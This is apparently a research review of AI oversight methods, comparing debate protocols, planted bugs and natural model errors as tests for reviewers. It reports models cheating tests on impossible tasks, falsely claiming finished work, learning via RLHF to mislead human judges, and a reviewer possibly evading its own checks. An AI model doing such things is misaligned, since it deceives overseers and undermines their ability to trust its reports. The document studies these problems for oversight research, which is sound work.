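*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a simpler protocol. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of her claims at random, with suitable probabilities, for further debate. If the debate goes through d levels, his chance of reaching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d.

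| Alice's argument at each level | ρ | Bob's guaranteed chance after three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of studies agree | 4 | 1 in 64 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 steps must be correct | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

In the first case, about 190 repetitions give Bob a 95% chance of catching a lie. This guarantee holds for each question, while the earlier one held only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses people's judgements only as answers to questions, without assuming anything else about how they judge.

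Both protocols keep a dishonest debater from benefiting from obfuscated arguments, but they also reject some correct arguments. A mathematical proof is normally as fragile as the case in the last row of the table, since one false step can ruin it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Their main theorem was wrong in an earlier preprint because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which three of them found and corrected.

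These theorems are about idealised debaters, and it is unclear how well language models would follow the strategies in them. But experimenters could already ask reviewers for probabilities. A reviewer would estimate how likely an argument is to be wrong, and the experimenters could score that estimate without knowing where the flaw is, as long as they knew whether the argument was wrong. They would have to mix in correct arguments of similar length and style, because otherwise a reviewer could score well by distrusting every long argument.

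## How planted flaws differ from the errors strong models make themselves

A planted flaw can be real, serious and hard to find but still be a poor stand-in for the errors a strong model makes when it is trying to do the task well. The model planting the flaw usually starts from correct work and changes a small part of it, so the rest is correct. A natural error may come from a mistaken approach, in which case much of the work is wrong and there may be no single faulty step.

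Suppose a program has to pay an amount in as few coins as possible. A correct program works out the best way to pay each smaller amount and builds up from there. An inserter might change one limit so that the program never considers the last type of coin. A model writing the program from scratch might instead always take the largest coin that fits. This works with coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, but with coins of 1, 3 and 4 it pays 6 as 4 + 1 + 1 instead of 3 + 3. Correcting one line won't fix this, because the method itself is wrong.

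A reviewer may notice the changed limit because it doesn't fit the lines around it. In the second program everything fits, and the model's comments will probably explain why taking the largest coin is a good idea. The second program is also harder to score, because the experimenters know which line the inserter changed in the first program but would struggle to say which line of the second contains the error.

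Natural errors can also be local, like the sign error that made OpenAI withdraw three of its mathematical manuscripts. So the question is how much natural and planted errors differ in practice, and whether reviewers do better on one kind than the other.

### Bugs planted on purpose and bugs made by accident

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) used the same agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, to produce both planted and accidental bugs. In one condition, they told it to plant a subtle bug that would break an existing test but that nobody could reliably detect by reading the code. In the other, they told it to think of a new feature and add it without disturbing what already worked. If the new feature broke an existing test, they kept the result as an accidental bug. They then had several models try to repair the bugs.

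| | Planted on purpose | Made by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed, on average | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Net lines added, on average | 12 | 416 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's repair rate | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5's repair rate | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o's repair rate | 13.4% | 18.5% |

The two stronger models had more trouble with the accidental bugs than with the planted ones, and the opposite was true for GPT-4o. Testing GPT-5 only on the planted bugs would not measure how well it repairs the accidental ones.

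The average size of the edits doesn't show how far the faults themselves were spread. The accidental edits contain a whole new feature, and the fault may be one line of it that takes only a small repair. Repairs in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, touch 1.2 files on average, so by size the planted bugs are closer to real ones than the accidental bugs are.

The planted and accidental bugs also differed in type. Most of the planted ones involved inconsistent stored data, or two parts of a program unintentionally sharing and changing the same object. The accidental bugs were spread more evenly across types, much like human bugs. But the prompt for planting bugs had suggested shared objects and corrupted state as examples, which may partly explain the narrow range. A different prompt would probably have produced bugs concentrated in other types.

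Sonwane and colleagues also trained a model on successful repairs. Adding repairs of planted bugs to its training data left its score on SWE-bench Verified at 49.9%, while adding repairs of accidental bugs raised it to 51.9%, a difference of about ten problems out of 500. This result is consistent with *RXSynth* (2026), a paper on bugs in Java programs, which warns that generated code can contain a genuine defect and still be a poor training example if the collection as a whole doesn't resemble real bugs.

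All of this concerns repair by models that knew something was broken. The accidental bugs also had to break an existing test, which excludes the natural errors that would worry people most, those the tests miss. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reports that accidental bugs from feature development look realistic, but that experimenters have little control over whether a usable one appears. Its own method instead learns to create bugs by reversing real bug fixes.

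### Planted bugs next to human ones

*Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) combines planted bugs with natural human bugs. It builds on TrickyBugs, a collection of 3,043 faulty programs that people had submitted to programming contests, with corrected versions for 1,361 of them. GPT-5 and OpenAI-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight model, each planted one bug in every program. The prompt listed five types of error, such as errors in conditions or loops, and included instructions to leave the human bugs alone and add no comments.

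| Programs | Human bug | Planted bug | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original submissions | Yes | No | 3,043 |
| Submissions edited by GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | 3,043 |
| Submissions edited by OpenAI-oss-20b | Yes | Yes | 3,043 |
| Corrected programs edited by GPT-5 | No | Yes | 1,361 |
| Corrected programs edited by OpenAI-oss-20b | No | Yes | 1,361 |

The collection contains 11,851 programs, 8,808 of them with a planted bug. Granger and colleagues automatically checked these only for syntax errors, so an unknown number of the edits may be harmless. Anyone using the collection can check the edits more thoroughly by running the tests, which are the same for every version of a program.

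For a first trial, the team took 45 of the more complex programs with only human bugs, 45 with only planted bugs and 45 with both. A model had to identify where the bugs came from, locate them and repair the program. It repaired programs with both kinds of bug least often, and it repaired none of those written in C++.

Granger and colleagues suggest that human and planted bugs interact in ways that make repair harder. They may, but two bugs are harder to repair than one even without any interaction. If a model repairs the human bug with probability 50% and the planted one with probability 60%, and the two are independent, it repairs both with probability

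0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

Only a rate clearly below this product would be evidence of an interaction. There were 15 C++ programs with both bugs, and a model with a true repair rate of 20% would fail on all 15 about 4% of the time, so the absence of any repairs is also weak evidence. A good control would be programs with two human bugs or two planted ones.

The collection has no programs with errors that a model made by accident, which are the most important group for planted-flaw experiments. Granger and colleagues agree that such errors would be more realistic, but they planted bugs because they considered natural ones infeasible to collect at scale. It is often unclear who or what wrote a piece of code, and many codebases are closed.

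### Natural model errors on the same designs

Having a model write the code avoids the problem of unclear authorship. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) used failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder models to design computer hardware in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Simulation had confirmed that each design was faulty. For 42 of the designs, the benchmark also included a version with an artificial bug, made by changing a single operator or value in the correct design. Twelve models reviewed both versions without running them.

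The reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural errors (5.6%) and 9 of 504 artificial ones (1.8%). Ten of the twelve models showed a difference in this direction. Mahmud's explanation is that an artificial bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own error is in code that the model generated to look right.

The comparison is cleaner than most because the task and the correct design are the same in both cases. It has three weaknesses as evidence about planted flaws. A fixed procedure made the artificial bugs, and a strong model would surely plant better ones. The natural errors came from fairly weak models. And the 504 reviews cover only 42 designs, so a single natural error that all twelve reviewers missed would account for 12 of the 28 misses. The paper's statistical test treats the reviews as independent, so it probably makes the result look more certain than it is.

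Mahmud also found that wrong labels can make a type of error look hard to catch. Reviewers had 118 apparent misses on the original 120 designs, but half came from six designs that weren't faulty and had failed only because of how the simulator handles timing. Before Mahmud removed these six designs, most of the twelve reviewers appeared to miss 30% to 50% of one generator's errors. Afterwards, nine missed none of them.

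### Reviewing on a smaller budget

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.1-Codex different amounts of computing effort to review changes to the company's code that contained known issues. As they reduced the budget, recall fell faster on code written by Codex, the company's coding agent, than on code written by people, and it was consistently higher on the human-written code. They suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify.

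This matters for planted flaws because a single test with a large budget could hide most of the difference, but a company that reviews a hundred thousand changes a day has reason to use a smaller budget.

The test set contains only issues that an earlier review model raised in comments and people confirmed. If model-written code contains more errors that both the earlier reviewer and the programmers missed, the true gap is larger than the measured one. It could also be smaller, and there is no way to determine which from this test.

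In everyday use, the gap looks modest. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and the author changes the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% for human-written changes. The reviewer may raise more false alarms on model-written code, or people may care less about polishing code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. They add that the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and that they watch for signs of it learning to avoid its own checks.

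It is also unclear whether the errors or the surrounding code caused the difference. Model-written code may be longer or harder to follow. Experimenters could test this by planting the same kinds of bug in both human-written and model-written programs. If recall on the planted bugs also fell faster in the model-written programs, the surrounding code would be at least partly responsible, and planting flaws in model-written work would reproduce some of the difficulty. If it didn't, the natural errors would be the more likely cause.

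### Errors that survive training

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that training leaves in place the errors people miss. This also suggests that planted flaws will be too easy to find. A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be.

Suppose a model makes 90 obvious errors, which reviewers catch 80% of the time, and 10 hidden ones, which they catch 10% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training removes exactly the errors they catch.

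| Rounds of training | Obvious errors left | Hidden errors left | Reviewers' catch rate on what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 73% |
| 1 | 18 | 9 | 57% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 16% |

In this simple version, after three rounds of training, the model makes 92% fewer errors, and reviewers catch only about one in six of those that remain. A catch rate measured at the beginning would be badly out of date, but the number of hidden errors hasn't grown.

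The paper also raises the worse possibility that training makes errors harder to spot over time. A model might learn to present wrong answers more persuasively because that also earns approval, and the number of hidden errors could then grow.

As evidence that models make errors in complex research work, the paper cites convincing but false mathematical proofs and models that oversell unfinished work. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. These figures don't directly test the argument that training concentrates errors where reviewers miss them. That would require comparing errors before and after training, which the paper doesn't do. The paper also acknowledges that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

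*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) does make such a comparison. People judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training didn't make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. Nobody intended this effect. The result is good evidence for the worse possibility, at least for hurried reviewers, since people had only about three to ten minutes per answer. It doesn't show that the errors would get past an expert who had a day to check.

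### Whether a prompted inserter reproduces the pressure

The Security Institute's researchers propose a future experiment in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team looks for them with the help of other agents. This planted-flaw experiment would only partly reproduce the pressure they describe.

A model prompted to insert flaws has to guess which ones reviewers will miss, and models are poor at predicting what people find difficult. Training doesn't require this guess, because the errors that survive it are the ones reviewers actually miss, even when neither the reviewers nor the model could describe the reviewers' mistakes.

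Experimenters can copy this selection by testing planted flaws on reviewers and discarding any that a reviewer catches. If an inserter plants nine obvious flaws for every hidden one, and the experimenters keep only those that three independent reviewers all miss, about 91% of the remaining flaws are hidden, by the same arithmetic as in the table. Filtering also raises the share of harmless edits, as it could in FLAWS, so experimenters need to check carefully that the remaining edits are really flaws. Training an inserter against reviewers, as Chen and colleagues did with a critic of mathematical reasoning, goes further than filtering because the inserter can learn to produce kinds of flaw it would otherwise rarely try.

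But filtering can't select an error that the inserter never plants. If the inserter only makes small edits to correct programs, any number of rounds will yield the small edits that are hardest to catch, but no program built on a mistaken method. Filtering also can't produce what the Security Institute's paper calls alien mistakes, which don't resemble human ones. In its example, an agent sets up a secret test of whether a model is scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test to the model. An agent makes such an error because the problem hasn't occurred to it, but an inserter would have to think of the problem to plant the error.

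A model that has been told to insert a flaw may carry detectable internal traces of that instruction. The 2024 study of human feedback tested probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes of this kind can detect deliberate deception in backdoored models, but they did not generalize to the misleading answers that training had produced by accident. A reviewer with access to the model's internals could therefore do very well on planted flaws and much worse on natural errors. This difference matters less for reviewers who see only the finished work.

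A model prompted to insert flaws does so deliberately, as a saboteur would, so it is a reasonable stand-in for one. It is a worse stand-in for an honest system whose mistakes have survived several rounds of human approval. To imitate that system, it would be better to train a model on approval from deliberately limited reviewers, then use stronger reviewers or tests to find the errors they missed.

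### Natural errors with an independent answer key

Experimenters can avoid planting flaws when the work can be checked without relying on a person's judgement. They can have a model attempt each task many times and collect its failures, so nobody has to invent the errors or understand them.

McAleese and colleagues sampled many ChatGPT solutions to the competition problems on which CriticGPT's predecessors gave people no significant help. They used the problems' test suites to sort the solutions into passing and failing ones. Contractors then had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions, one passing and one failing, was correct. They couldn't run the code, but some had a model's critique of both solutions.

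People found this harder as the problems got harder. The team suspects the critiques didn't help because it used far more computing power to find solutions than to criticise them. It had to sample many solutions to get pairs that were difficult to tell apart, but asked the critic for only one critique of each solution.

Critics from the same project caught many more planted bugs than people did. But the test on contest problems used an early critic without the search procedure that improved CriticGPT's later critiques, and contest problems are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that success on planted flaws fails to carry over to natural errors. The contest result does show that such a test can be built, and that it can be hard enough that a critic that looks good elsewhere fails it. McAleese and colleagues expected the approach to become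 more attractive as models improve.

The answer key becomes less reliable on harder problems, however. Test suites are incomplete, so a few wrong solutions pass. Let p be the share of the model's solutions that are truly correct, and f the share of its wrong solutions that pass the tests anyway. The share of passing solutions that are in fact wrong is

(1 − p) × f / (p + (1 − p) × f).

With f at one in a thousand, this gives the following.

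| Solutions that are truly correct | Passing solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and the tests also pass one wrong solution in those thousand attempts. Half of the solutions that pass would then be wrong, and a reviewer who pointed this out would lose marks. The more attempts it takes to find a correct solution, the better the tests have to be. The label "wrong" is more reliable, since a solution that fails a valid test is wrong however many attempts it took.

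An answer key of this kind also doesn't show where the error is, so experimenters can score a reviewer's verdict but not its explanation. Verdicts alone can be misleading. In Mahmud's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8% of the faulty designs, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. Any such test therefore needs correct solutions as well as wrong ones, ideally to the same problems.

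Outside programming and mathematics, there are few independent answers to check a model's work against. The Security Institute's researchers suggest giving a model research projects that were completed after its training data ends, then comparing its results with the published ones. This would produce natural errors in the kind of work they worry about, although published results can be wrong too.

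### Errors that people overlooked for decades

Old software is another source of errors that nobody planted. In 2026, for example, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. For many such bugs, the finder can show that the bug is real by supplying an input that makes the software fail.

These bugs come closer than almost any planted flaw to being superhuman in the weak sense, because qualified people had every opportunity to find them. But a bug's age is only a crude measure of its difficulty, since we don't know how many people have read the code. A bug in a line that three people have read carefully in 27 years may be easier to find than one in a line that a hundred people have read in a month. These bugs aren't superhuman in the strong sense, because programmers can normally follow the explanation once a model has pointed them out.

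People also wrote most of this old code, so its bugs are mistakes that people make and then overlook. A strong model's own mistakes may be quite different. Once a bug is published, later models may also recognise it from their training data. Experimenters would have to use bugs found after the reviewing model's training data ends, or keep new ones secret for a while, which is awkward if the software is in use and needs repair.

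The largest difference is that nobody knows how many natural flaws go undetected. In DARPA's contest, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and 18 natural ones. If they found natural ones at the same rate, there were about 21 and they missed three. If they found only 30%, there were 60 and they missed 42.
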